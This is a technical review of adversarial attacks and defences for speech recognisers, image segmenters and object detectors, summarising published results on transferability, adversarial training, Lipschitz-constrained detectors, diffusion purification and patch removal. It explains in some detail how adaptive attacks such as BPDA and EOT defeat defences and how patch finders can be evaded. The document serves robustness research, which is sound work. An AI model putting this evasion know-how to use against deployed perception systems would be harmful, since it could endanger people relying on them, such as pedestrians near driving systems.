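In 2021, Hadi Abdullah and colleagues reported that targeted attacks on speech recognisers almost never transfer, even between two models trained on the same data with the same settings and random seed. This would make such attacks useless against a system whose weights are secret. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. The transfer rate on DeepSpeech stayed at 0% whichever component they changed, so they built a much smaller recogniser for nine spoken digits and trained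 five identical copies.

42% of targeted examples transferred between these copies. Replacing the recurrent network with a convolutional layer raised the rate to 88%, and replacing the fixed frequency features with learned ones raised it to 60%. When the model gave a single label for the whole clip instead of a character per frame, 99% transferred. A larger vocabulary lowered the rate to 19%, and longer sentences lowered it to 4%.

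Olivier, Abdullah and Raj found an important exception in *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), which appeared at a workshop in 2023 as *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*. Self-supervised models such as Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT first learn from unlabelled audio by predicting hidden parts of it, and then learn from transcripts. The attack minimised the summed loss of a Wav2Vec 2.0 model and a HuBERT model, and used a third model to decide which perturbation to keep. The table shows some results on other models for 85 recordings, with perturbations at 30 dB.

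| Model attacked | Unlabelled training audio | Targeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | Audiobooks | 80.9 |
| Data2Vec Large | Audiobooks | 66 |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | Audiobooks | 50.4 |
| WavLM Base | Audiobooks and other speech | 21.7 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 19.7 |
| Speech2Text | None | 7.3 |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6.5 |

The success rate here is one minus the word error rate (WER) against the target sentence, so 50% means that about half the words were right, not half the sentences. The two models the attacker used for optimisation were also trained on audiobooks, which probably explains why the attack transferred less well to models trained on other audio.

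Self-supervised pretraining accounts for most of the difference between the two sets of results. Olivier and colleagues trained Wav2Vec 2.0 models with the same architecture but without pretraining, and found that perturbations hardly transferred to them. The gap remains between models of similar accuracy. A pretrained model with a word error rate of 11.1% reproduced about 43% of the target's characters when attacked with perturbations made on larger pretrained models, while a model without pretraining and with a word error rate of 11.3% reproduced only 7 to 11%. Two random sentences agree on 15 to 20% of their characters, so the second result is no better than chance.

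Olivier and colleagues suggest that a full target sentence is so specific that an attack transfers between two models only if both rely on many of the same features of the sound. Two recognisers trained only on transcripts can learn different features, because speech contains more cues than transcription needs. Predicting hidden audio forces a model to learn nearly all of these cues, so pretrained models should share more features. Olivier and colleagues did not measure this overlap, but one experiment supports the first part of their argument. Between small models without self-supervised pretraining, 18% of attacks transferred when the target only added the word "But" before the correct transcript.

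Olivier and colleagues kept dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, active during optimisation. Without dropout, the attack worked faster on the model it was computed on but did not transfer to other models.

Whisper was trained on labelled audio without this kind of pretraining, and the failure of attacks to transfer to it or between its sizes fits the same pattern. However, Liao and colleagues reached a WER of about 40% on HuBERT with an untargeted attack that was computed on Whisper small and altered speech features instead of the waveform. Whisper's weights are public, so an attacker who knows that a system runs an unmodified copy can compute the perturbation on the same model and doesn't need transfer.

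## Changing the model: adversarial training and limits on sensitivity

Attackers can often get a copy of the target model, so a defender can't rely on attacks failing to transfer. Model hardening is meant to work even when the attacker can compute the model's gradients. The usual method is adversarial training. Another approach limits how much the model's output can change when the input changes. Both usually reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

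### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on clean examples. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the fixed-budget attack problem, which developers approximate with a short run of projected gradient descent (PGD):

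1. Take a batch of labelled images or recordings.
2. Run k steps of the attack against the model as it currently stands.
3. Compute the loss on the resulting adversarial examples, often together with some clean ones.
4. Update the weights and go on to the next batch.

Adversarial training has to compute new attacks for every batch because the model's weights keep changing. Each attack step takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, and so does the weight update. As Croce and colleagues note, training with k attack steps therefore takes k + 1 times as much computation. Going through the 10,582 training images of Pascal VOC 50 times takes 529,100 pairs of passes in ordinary training and about 3.2 million with a five-step attack.

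Using fewer attack steps in training is risky, because the model may then resist only weak attacks. Gu and colleagues trained a PSPNet on three-step examples, and it partly withstood 10 steps of PGD but collapsed after 100.

### Three training schemes for segmentation

*Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) was the first broad study of adversarial training for segmentation. Its basic scheme fills half of each batch with clean images and half with adversarial ones, computed in three steps with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. This lowered accuracy on clean images, which Xu, Zhao and Jia attributed to pixels near a decision boundary. The network's features for the clean and attacked versions of such a pixel are very different, so it is hard to fit both with one set of weights.

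Their improved scheme, DDC-AT, adds two branches to the network. A mask branch predicts which clean pixels would change class under attack, and an auxiliary branch learns to label those pixels. The main branch handles the other clean pixels and all the adversarial ones. During training, fewer clean pixels change class under attack, so the main branch takes over nearly all of them. The developers then discard the other two branches, so the finished network is no slower than before.

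In Xu and colleagues' own tests on Pascal VOC, an undefended PSPNet scored 76.9% on clean images and 5.4% after six attack steps. The basic scheme scored 74.3% and 27.9%, and DDC-AT scored 76.0% and 33.8%. They reported that raising the number of steps to 10 or 20 changed the scores by at most 2.5 points, and took this as a sign that they had found the lower limit.

Tests with stronger attacks contradicted this. Croce and colleagues ran their ensemble attack, SEA, on a DDC-AT network, and its mIoU fell to 0.1% at a budget of only 2/255. At 4/255, both this network and one trained with the basic scheme had an mIoU of zero. The scaling error that Agnihotri and colleagues found in the released test code probably explains much of the gap.

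Gu and colleagues generated their training examples with SegPGD, which gives more weight to pixels that the model still classifies correctly. Their PSPNet, trained with seven steps, scored 74.5% on clean images and 17.0% after 100 steps of SegPGD at 8/255. The trained network isn't public, so Croce and colleagues could not test it with SEA, which would probably have lowered the score further.

Croce and colleagues kept the ordinary PGD attack, with a budget of 4/255, but changed the backbone that training starts from. Developers normally start with a backbone that has already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and such backbones fail at budgets as small as 1/255. PIR-AT, short for "pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training", starts with a backbone from a classifier that has itself had adversarial training. The rest of the network starts from random weights. The table shows the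 mIoU on Pascal VOC in per cent. UPerNet is a segmentation design, used here with ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional backbone.

| Training | Network | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, 3 steps | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 74.5 | – | 17.0 (SegPGD only) | – |
| PIR-AT, 5 steps | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 68.9 | 47.7 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
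| PGD, ordinary backbone, 5 steps | UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 | 4.7 |
| PIR-AT, 5 steps | UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |

Croce and colleagues say that their UPerNet beats SegPGD training by at least 17.6 points at 8/255, but the UPerNet also has a newer design and backbone. On the same PSPNet, PIR-AT scores 11.2% against 17.0% for SegPGD training, but it faced a much stronger attack and had trained for half the budget. The available figures therefore don't show which scheme is better on equal terms.

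The evidence for the robust backbone is clearer, because Croce and colleagues changed only the starting point. With two-step attacks and 50 rounds of training, a UPerNet with an ordinary backbone kept 0.1% mIoU at 4/255, while one with a robust backbone kept 60.8%. The robust backbone mostly makes training faster. After 300 rounds with five-step attacks, the network with an ordinary backbone reached 64.8% at 4/255 and 35.1% at 8/255, almost the same as PIR-AT after 50 rounds. Those 50 rounds don't include training the robust classifier, though developers can download one.

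Results are worse on ADE20K, a harder set of varied scenes. PIR-AT reached 31.7% on clean images, 17.2% at 4/255 and 4.9% at 8/255. A network that had gained almost no robustness from two-step training scored 36.4% on clean images, so gaining robustness lowered the clean-image score by nearly 5 points.

### Does a better attack make better training examples?

Croce and colleagues also tried training with the losses that make SEA strong, and found no improvement over plain cross-entropy. They had expected this for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, because its gradient vanishes at badly misclassified pixels, which helps an attacker but hinders a network that still has to learn to classify them.

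Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, argue that the choice of pixels matters. Their attack, EroSeg, starts with pixels that the model classifies correctly but with a confidence below 0.8, which often lie near the edges of objects. At each step t it raises the threshold:

τₜ = 1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t)

The threshold is 0.91 after one step and 0.98 after three, so the attack gradually spreads to pixels with higher confidence. By then the pixels around them may already be misclassified, which makes it harder for the model to use context to correct an error. The loss also weights object pixels more than twice as heavily as background pixels.

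The table shows the mIoU of DeepLabV3 on Pascal VOC after training on seven-step examples from each attack. The budget is 8/255.

| Attack used in training | Clean (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.23 | 8.60 | 5.50 |
| PGD | 65.84 | 38.01 | 25.13 |
| SegPGD | 67.94 | 36.86 | 24.55 |
| CosPGD | 66.07 | 37.22 | 25.08 |
| EroSeg | 71.49 | 39.88 | 26.59 |

SegPGD and CosPGD are stronger attacks than PGD, but training on them made the network no more robust here. Training on EroSeg examples gained only about 1.5 points over PGD after 20 attack steps. The advantage was clearer on clean images, where the network scored almost 6 points higher.

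Song and colleagues tested the trained networks only with PGD and a Carlini-Wagner attack. Doubling the number of PGD steps lowered the score of every hardened network in the table by more than 12 points, so the scores had not levelled off. The collapse of DDC-AT under SEA is a good reason to treat these scores as upper limits on the networks' robustness.

Segmentation models without special training do much worse. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* covers 76 trained segmentation models, and at 8/255 nearly all of them failed too completely to be compared. Under L2 attacks, models with higher clean accuracy also tended to be more robust. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* also covers adversarially trained segmentation models and concludes that such training helps but leaves a large gap.

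### Detectors have two losses that can conflict

The same benchmark tested 61 object detectors and found little or no link between accuracy on clean images and robustness. A few newer designs, including DINO and RTMDet, did relatively well, but only with large backbones. The tests used general-purpose attacks such as PGD so that every detector faced the same attacks. The results can therefore be used to rank detectors, but not to measure their worst-case performance. DINO, for instance, lost nearly all its mAP to the 2026 attack on its attention scores.

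Adversarial training is harder for a detector because its loss has one part for each object's class and another for the position of the object's box. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, computed the gradient of each part with respect to the image. The two gradients differed in size and only partly agreed in direction.

If the class loss has a gradient of +3 at one colour value and the box loss has a gradient of −2, their sum is +1. An attack on the total loss therefore increases the value, which raises the class loss but lowers the box loss. When the two gradients have opposite signs, the larger one determines the direction of the change. If one part of the loss usually has the larger gradient, the detector rarely trains on examples that greatly raise the other part.

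*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) found that attacking the total loss during training worked no better than attacking the class loss alone, and sometimes worked worse. Its method computes a separate attack on each part of the loss and keeps only the more damaging one, a rule taken from earlier work. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) instead caps each part of the loss so that neither can dominate, and balances the loss across the classes in the image.

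Clean and adversarial images also conflict during training. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, found that a detector hardened with Zhang and Wang's method lost much of its accuracy on both kinds of image. Accuracy fell more for the predicted classes than for the boxes, which stayed fairly close to the objects.

The object detector RobustDet uses different filters for clean and adversarial images. A small network estimates the probability that an image is adversarial, and the detector uses this probability to mix its convolution filters. Another component uses reconstruction to keep the features consistent. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), RobustDet scores higher than two adversarial training methods on both clean and adversarial images, but its mAP still falls by at least 20 points under attack. Attackers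 could also target the probability estimate, since an adversarial image that passes as clean would get the wrong filters.

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, concluded that earlier defences of this kind had given a false sense of security. They found that adversarially pretrained backbones were essential for robustness, as Croce and colleagues did for segmentation in the same year. Brief adversarial training starting from such a backbone made detectors much more robust than previous methods had, without changing their structure.

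### Hardened speech recognisers and an attack on speech features

Liao and colleagues tested four versions of adversarial training on Whisper small. The table shows the word error rate (WER) on English audiobooks. VMI-FGSM is an iterative attack designed to transfer between models, and the muting attack uses the short sound that makes Whisper end its transcript immediately.

| Attack | Undefended (%) | Four hardened models (%) |
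|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 5.70–5.86 |
| PGD | 61.06 | 8.13–9.80 |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84 | 30.29–39.14 |
| Muting sound | 99.52 | 5.94–6.11 |
| Feature attack | 75.43 | 67.23–71.26 |

Liao and colleagues computed every attack on the undefended model and then played the results to the hardened ones. The hardened models appeared almost fully protected against PGD and the muting sound, and made about one extra error per hundred words on clean speech. Their low error rates under attack show that these attacks transfer poorly to a retrained model, but not what an attacker could do with the hardened model's own gradients. The muting sound also fails to transfer between Whisper models of different sizes, so any retraining might have stopped it. The main comparison doesn't test this because it includes no model retrained only on clean speech.

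The feature attack in the last row is their own. It never adds noise to the waveform directly. A speech model called WavLM first converts the recording x into a sequence of features E(x), which describe the sounds being spoken. The attack changes these features, and a vocoder V, a network that generates speech from features, turns them back into sound:

x′ = V(E(x) + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖E(x)‖

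Gradient steps adjust the perturbation δ to make the correct transcript less likely on the Whisper small model. Penalties discourage abrupt changes between neighbouring frames and extra energy at high frequencies. The search stays close to natural-sounding speech because a vocoder generates the sound, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) can produce any waveform within its limit on perturbation size.

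Converting the speech to features and back does little harm by itself. When Liao and colleagues left out the attack loss, the WER was 6.6%. Ten volunteers could hear no difference between the clean and altered recordings in 86% of pairs, and they transcribed the altered speech with a WER of 5.47%. In a small test with 100 sentences played through a loudspeaker and recorded on smartphones, the WER was 78.23% for altered speech and 7.45% for unaltered speech.

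The feature attack lost only 4 to 8 points on the hardened models. Results on Mandarin were similar, with character error rates of about 66% on the hardened models and 72% on the undefended one. This is probably because the hardened models were trained to resist small amounts of added noise, while regenerated speech can differ from the original waveform in many other ways. Solving the min-max problem does not guarantee robustness to changes outside its budget.

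### The Lipschitz constant

Another way to harden a model is to limit its sensitivity to any change in the input. A function g has a Lipschitz constant K if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖δ‖₂ for every x and δ

If a network's Lipschitz constant K is 1, an input change of length 0.5 changes the output by at most 0.5, whichever attack produced it. Computing the smallest valid K for a deep network is intractable, but the product of the layers' constants is an upper limit. In a network of 16 layers with a constant of 1.5 each, the limit is 1.5¹⁶, or about 657. If every layer has a constant of 1, the limit for the whole network is also 1.

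For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, the most by which W can stretch any vector. Dividing W by this value brings the constant down to 1, but directions with small singular values then shrink at every layer, and the training signal fades with them. It is better to push all the singular values towards 1, and Lébé and colleagues do this by repeating the step

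W ← 1.5W − 0.5WWᵀW

Each repetition turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

LipSSD, a version of the one-stage detector SSD, uses such layers and replaces most of the other operations with ones that don't amplify changes in their input. The part that predicts the boxes has no limit on its sensitivity, because researchers don't yet know how well constrained networks can predict continuous values such as coordinates. The robustness of LipSSD as a whole is therefore not proven, although similar limits can certify the robustness of classifiers and segmentation models.

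A network that can't react sharply to small changes also has trouble separating similar images of different classes. Lébé and colleagues control this trade-off with a factor τ that multiplies the class scores inside the loss. A larger τ raises accuracy on clean images but reduces robustness. They also built SLipSSD, whose rescaled layers allow a higher Lipschitz constant in exchange for better accuracy.

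### LipSSD compared with adversarial training

On clean Pascal VOC images, the constraint lowered mAP from 78.7% for an ordinary SSD to 65.1% for SLipSSD and 56.6% for LipSSD. Under an attack that makes objects vanish, with an L2 budget of 3, LipSSD scored 37.4%, SLipSSD 19.5% and the ordinary SSD 2.2%.

Lébé and colleagues then trained both SSD and SLipSSD with Zhang and Wang's method, which attacks the class loss and the box loss separately. The table shows the mAP in per cent at an L2 budget of 5. Neither model was trained on the attacks in the last four columns, which include Dense Adversary Generation (DAG).

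| Detector | Clean | Class loss | Box loss | Vanishing | False objects | Wrong classes | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| SSD, adversarially trained | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 38.4 | 15.1 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 13.6 | 0.7 |
| SLipSSD, adversarially trained | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 36.2 | 53.7 | 20.3 |

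The adversarially trained SSD and SLipSSD have almost the same clean accuracy, so their scores under attack are easy to compare. Adversarial training was far more effective than SLipSSD against all six attacks. Combining the two methods slightly lowered the scores against the two attacks used in training but raised them against the other four, by 15.3 points against mislabelling and only 1.6 to 5.2 points against the other three.

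Lébé and colleagues argue that adversarial training may not carry over to new attacks, but their table only mildly supports this. The adversarially trained SSD resisted the four unfamiliar attacks about as well as the two it had trained on. But all six make small changes to the pixels, so the table doesn't show how the model handles a different kind of change, which the feature attack tested for speech.

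The training recipe also affected the results. When Lébé and colleagues followed the original recipe, which includes batch normalisation (rescaling each layer's values using averages over the batch), the adversarially trained SSD scored only 46.6% on clean images. Training without batch normalisation and with a different optimiser raised this to 64.1% and also made the model more robust.

LipSSD lost much less accuracy on KITTI, the driving data with only three classes. It scored 76.8% on clean images, compared with 79.8% for the ordinary SSD and 80.0% for SLipSSD. At an L2 budget of 1, the vanishing attack left the ordinary SSD with 32.7% and LipSSD with 75.9%. But this budget is tiny, because spreading it evenly over all the colour values in a 1,024 × 1,024-pixel image would change each by about 0.14 of a brightness step. Changing every value by 8/255 would use an L2 budget of about 56.

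Training LipSSD took about twice as long as training an ordinary SSD, whereas five-step adversarial training takes about six times as long. The trained detector runs at normal speed. The method can't yet start from pretrained weights, which may explain part of the lost accuracy. There is also no settled way to constrain the attention layers of a detection transformer.

### When the lost accuracy is worth it

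Whether hardening a model is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks happen. If hardening lowers the score on clean inputs by a points and raises it on attacked inputs by b points, the average score improves once the share of attacked inputs exceeds a / (a + b). The table applies this formula to some of the results above. For Whisper, the points are reductions in WER. The figures are rough because mIoU and mAP over a mixed set of images are not exact averages.

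| Hardened model | Attack | Cost on clean inputs | Gain under attack | Break-even share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, PIR-AT | SEA, 4/255 | 2.0 | about 65 | 3 |
| DeepLabV3, PGD training | PGD, 8/255 | 10.4 | 19.6 | 35 |
| DeepLabV3, EroSeg training | PGD, 8/255 | 4.7 | 21.1 | 18 |
| SSD, adversarially trained | Vanishing, L2 of 5 | 14.6 | 32.2 | 31 |
| LipSSD on KITTI | Vanishing, L2 of 1 | 3.0 | 43.2 | 6 |
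| Whisper small, adversarially trained | PGD, transferred | 1.0 | 52.4 | 2 |
| Whisper small, adversarially trained | Feature attack | 1.0 | 4.2 | 19 |

The budgets and attacks differ, so the table isn't a ranking of the methods. The two Whisper rows describe the same hardened model, and its break-even share rises tenfold when the attacker changes speech features instead of the waveform. A stronger attack on the DeepLabV3 networks would probably raise their break-even shares too.

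The calculation also treats every error as equally harmful. Missing a pedestrian can do far more harm than slightly misplacing a box, and an attacker can choose the moment when an error does the most damage. A loss of several points might therefore be justified for a driving system even if attacks are very rare, but perhaps not for a podcast transcription service.

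## Cleaning the input: compression, purification and patch removal

Input cleaning alters the recording or image before it reaches the model, on the assumption that this damages a perturbation more than the content. Speech stays intelligible after compression, filtering or a little added noise, but these steps disturb the exact values that a computed perturbation depends on. Random noise, for example, partly protected Whisper against one attack. Such results don't show whether cleaning still works when the attacker has prepared for it.

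### Compression and rounding

In *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Seeber (2020) attacked a speech recogniser with the fast gradient sign method and then compressed the adversarial recordings as MP3 files. Compression lowered the character error rate on these recordings but raised it on recordings with ordinary noise. Seeber concluded that MP3 compression reduces only adversarial noise.

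However, an attacker can prepare for MP3 compression, as Carlini and Wagner had shown in their attack on DeepSpeech. They ran the real compression at every step but computed the gradient as if compression left the sound unchanged. The resulting examples still produced the chosen sentence after compression, but the perturbation had to be about 15 dB louder, or 5.6 times the amplitude.

Rounding, also called quantisation, shows why such a crude gradient can work. Suppose a defence rounds every sample of a 16-bit recording to the nearest multiple of 256. A tiny change to a sample almost never alters the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero and useless to the attacker. But if the attacker adds 10 to every sample, about 10 in 256 of them (4%) cross a rounding boundary and jump by 256, so the average change is still 10. Rounding concentrates the perturbation in fewer samples without removing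 it, and a gradient of 1 correctly describes the average effect.

### Gradient masking and the 2018 test

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned this trick into a general test for defences. They describe three ways in which a defence can mask its gradients, and an answer to each:

- The defence includes a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass only, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
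- The defence is random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as in expectation over transformation (EOT).
- The defence runs a long chain of computations, through which gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The attacker uses BPDA here too, or searches only among inputs that the defence would leave unchanged.

For a cleaning step g that roughly preserves its input, followed by a model f, the simplest form of BPDA is

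gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the cleaned input g(x)

The attacker has to run the real cleaning step on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on both the forward and backward passes, the attack was far weaker or failed completely.

They applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. One paper had proposed five ways of cleaning images, including JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels. The strongest had kept accuracy on ImageNet above 60%, but the new attacks reduced it to 0%. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace an image with a more probable one close to it, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image,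 and its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging over those choices lowered its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

The paper also lists symptoms of gradient masking that a defender can check for:

- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
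- The model still gets some inputs right when the attacker may change them without limit.

### Rebuilding the speech

A more thorough way to clean a recording is to regenerate the speech. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) converts the recording to a spectrogram, then uses a vocoder to rebuild the waveform. The vocoder was trained on ordinary speech, so it may fail to reproduce the unnatural parts of an adversarial recording. According to the survey by Huynh and colleagues, this lowered the attacks' success rate, but an attacker with access to the vocoder could fool it and the recogniser together. Adding random noise worked better than the vocoder on both recognisers in the study.

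Resynthesis also depends on a generator trained on clean data producing only harmless outputs. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces an image of a digit with the closest one its generator can produce, but Athalye and colleagues found that some of the generator's possible outputs were adversarial. The attack on speech features by Liao and colleagues suggests that speech generators have the same problem, because a vocoder generated all of its adversarial recordings.

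### AudioPure: adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic data by removing a little of the noise at a time. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, used one to clean recordings. Their defence, AudioPure, adapts an image defence called DiffPure and needs no adversarial examples for training. It works in three stages:

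1. Mix the recording x with random noise z to get √a · x + √(1 − a) · z, where a is slightly below 1.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the noise, remove part of it, and repeat for a set number of steps, usually three.
3. Pass the result to the speech model.

The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and the diffusion model then restores the speech. If the model uses the noise schedule that Wu and colleagues give for their spectrogram version, three steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024, which is 12 times the 0.002 limit they set on the attacker's change to any sample.

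The AudioPure tests used recordings of the spoken digits 0 to 9. Each recording contains one word, so the table shows accuracy in per cent instead of word error rate (WER). The attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD), and the attacker has full knowledge of the defence.

| Defence | Clean | L∞, 10 steps | L∞, 100 steps | L2, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Median smoothing | 100 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
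| Downsampling | 99 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low-pass filter | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 86 | 71 | 65 |
| AudioPure on the waveform | 97 | 89 | 84 | 84 |
| AudioPure on the spectrogram | 99 | 92 | 71 | 49 |

Smoothing, downsampling and filtering gave almost no protection. In one test, a low-pass filter stopped the sound that mutes Whisper, but the attacker had not prepared for the filter. With an ordinary speech denoiser, accuracy was 13% after 10 attack steps and 1% after 70.

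The defender has to choose the amount of noise without knowing the attacker's budget. With ten attack steps at a budget of 0.002, accuracy was 94% after one diffusion step but 67% after ten diffusion steps, because the extra noise also destroyed part of the speech. At a budget of 0.016, accuracy was 0% after one diffusion step and 69% after five.

AudioPure also slows the system down. On a desktop graphics card, the system took 0.10 seconds to process a one-second recording without AudioPure, 0.55 seconds with one diffusion step and 1.02 seconds with three, which is slightly too slow to keep up with live speech.

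### How well AudioPure has been tested

Wu and colleagues could compute the gradient through every diffusion step, so they did not need BPDA. They also averaged gradients over the random noise, and using more draws barely changed the result. AudioPure doesn't show two symptoms of gradient masking. With five diffusion steps, its accuracy fell from 82% to zero as the attack budget rose from 0.01 to 0.05, and the white-box attack did slightly more damage than a black-box one, which left accuracy at 86%. AudioPure was not the better defence in every test, since adversarial training kept 92% accuracy under the black-box attack.

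Transcribing a sentence is much harder than recognising one of ten digits. If each word independently had an 84% chance of being right, only about 17% of ten-word sentences would be error-free. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) tested a similar idea on full transcription of LibriSpeech audiobooks. The defence adds noise, removes it with speech enhancement, and combines several transcripts by vote. Under adaptive attacks, the attacker needed perturbations ten times as large to get even part of the target sentence, and the word error rate under untargeted attacks improved by 30 to 50%.

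The more computation a defence needs, the longer it takes to test properly. An attack on AudioPure with 100 steps and ten random draws per step runs the whole system 1,000 times, which would take about 17 minutes for a one-second recording, not counting the time to compute gradients. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) combined BPDA and EOT to attack purifiers that protect detectors of synthetic speech. It left WavePurifier out of this test because each run needs three diffusion passes, and assumed that it would behave like DiffPure. However, Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust just because attacking it takes longer.

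### Finding a patch and blacking it out

Compression and smoothing may leave much of an adversarial patch intact because its changes to the image can be so strong. Defenders can instead try to find the patch and remove it. *Segment and Complete* (SAC; Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) does this for object detectors. A small segmentation network marks the patch pixels, a second step fills in the patch's shape, and the detector receives the image with that area blacked out.

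Liu and colleagues trained the patch finder in two stages. They first attacked the detector to make 55,000 images with patches, and trained the patch finder to mark the patch in each one. They then attacked the patch finder to compute patches it would fail to mark, and trained it on those as well. The second stage needs neither the detector nor human labels, because they already know where they inserted each patch.

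The patch finder may still miss part of a patch. The shape-completion step assumes that the patch is a square of one of several known sizes. It considers every possible square and blacks out those that differ from the marked pixels by no more than a set tolerance. If the patch finder marks 8,000 of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 × 100 patch and 500 pixels outside it, the marked area differs from the true square by 2,500 pixels (2,000 missed and 500 wrongly marked), or 25% of the patch. With a tolerance of at least 25%, the blacked-out area is certain to cover the whole patch.

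In practice, the algorithm starts with a tolerance of 10% and raises it only if no square matches, which weakens the guarantee. If an attacker gets the patch finder to mark only a 25 × 25 corner of the patch, that corner matches the smallest permitted square, so the search stops and leaves most of the patch in the image.

Adversarial pixel masking, another defence of this kind, requires only that the attack look like a patch. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it works with different pretrained detectors and makes them much more robust without a substantial loss of performance on clean images. An attacker could also target the masking step, so the defence's robustness also depends on how well that step withstands attacks optimised against it.

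### Clean images with patch-like objects

With SAC, the detector's mAP on clean COCO images stayed at 49.0%. This is an average over 1,000 ordinary photographs, so it is weak evidence of how SAC handles rare objects that resemble a patch, such as a poster with a busy pattern. The second training stage trains the patch finder to mark anything patch-like, and if it marks a harmless object, the detector can no longer detect that object.

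Blacking out an area can also create errors. In one image shown by Liu and colleagues, the detector reports the black square as a television, and they note that such squares also resemble traffic lights and suitcases. They suggest training the detector on images with random black squares to reduce these false detections. In another image, the patch covers the objects, so removing it does not bring them back.

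PAD, a newer defence that uses the Segment Anything Model to find patches, has a more serious problem. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that PAD tends to mistake people for patches in real scenes. It then removes them from the image, which hides them from the detector as the attacker intended.

### When the attacker also targets the patch finder

Liu and colleagues compared an attack on the detector alone with an attack on the detector and the defence together. They used BPDA for the cleaning methods and a similar substitute gradient for the steps in SAC that have no gradient. The table shows the mAP in per cent on COCO with patches of 100 × 100 pixels. Local gradient smoothing dampens areas where the colours change abruptly.

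| Defence | Clean | Attack on the detector | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

JPEG compression kept less than a sixth of its apparent benefit once the attacker took it into account, while SAC lost only one point. Most of SAC's robustness came from training the patch finder on attacks against itself. With neither this training nor shape completion, the mAP under the combined attack was 18.7%. The training raised it to 40.5%, and shape completion added the last 3.5 points.

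The evidence from printed patches is limited. In a set of 138 photographs, SAC reduced the number of successful targeted attacks from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%).

SAC did much worse in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, which tested patches that hide people from 11 detectors. The average precision for people was 30.7% without a defence, 60.9% with SAC and 76.1% with PAD. However, PAD took about 30 seconds per image, while SAC took 44 milliseconds. SAC often missed patches unlike those it had trained on. Against AdvCloak patches, average precision was 4.2% with SAC's original patch finder and 71.3% after retraining it on more varied patches, which did not include AdvCloak.

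SAC was weak against the benchmark's adaptive attacks, although Liu and colleagues had measured only a one-point loss. The two tests used different patches and images, so both results may be correct. But a defence has to withstand every attack within its threat model, and Athalye and colleagues point out that a single successful attack shows that it doesn't.

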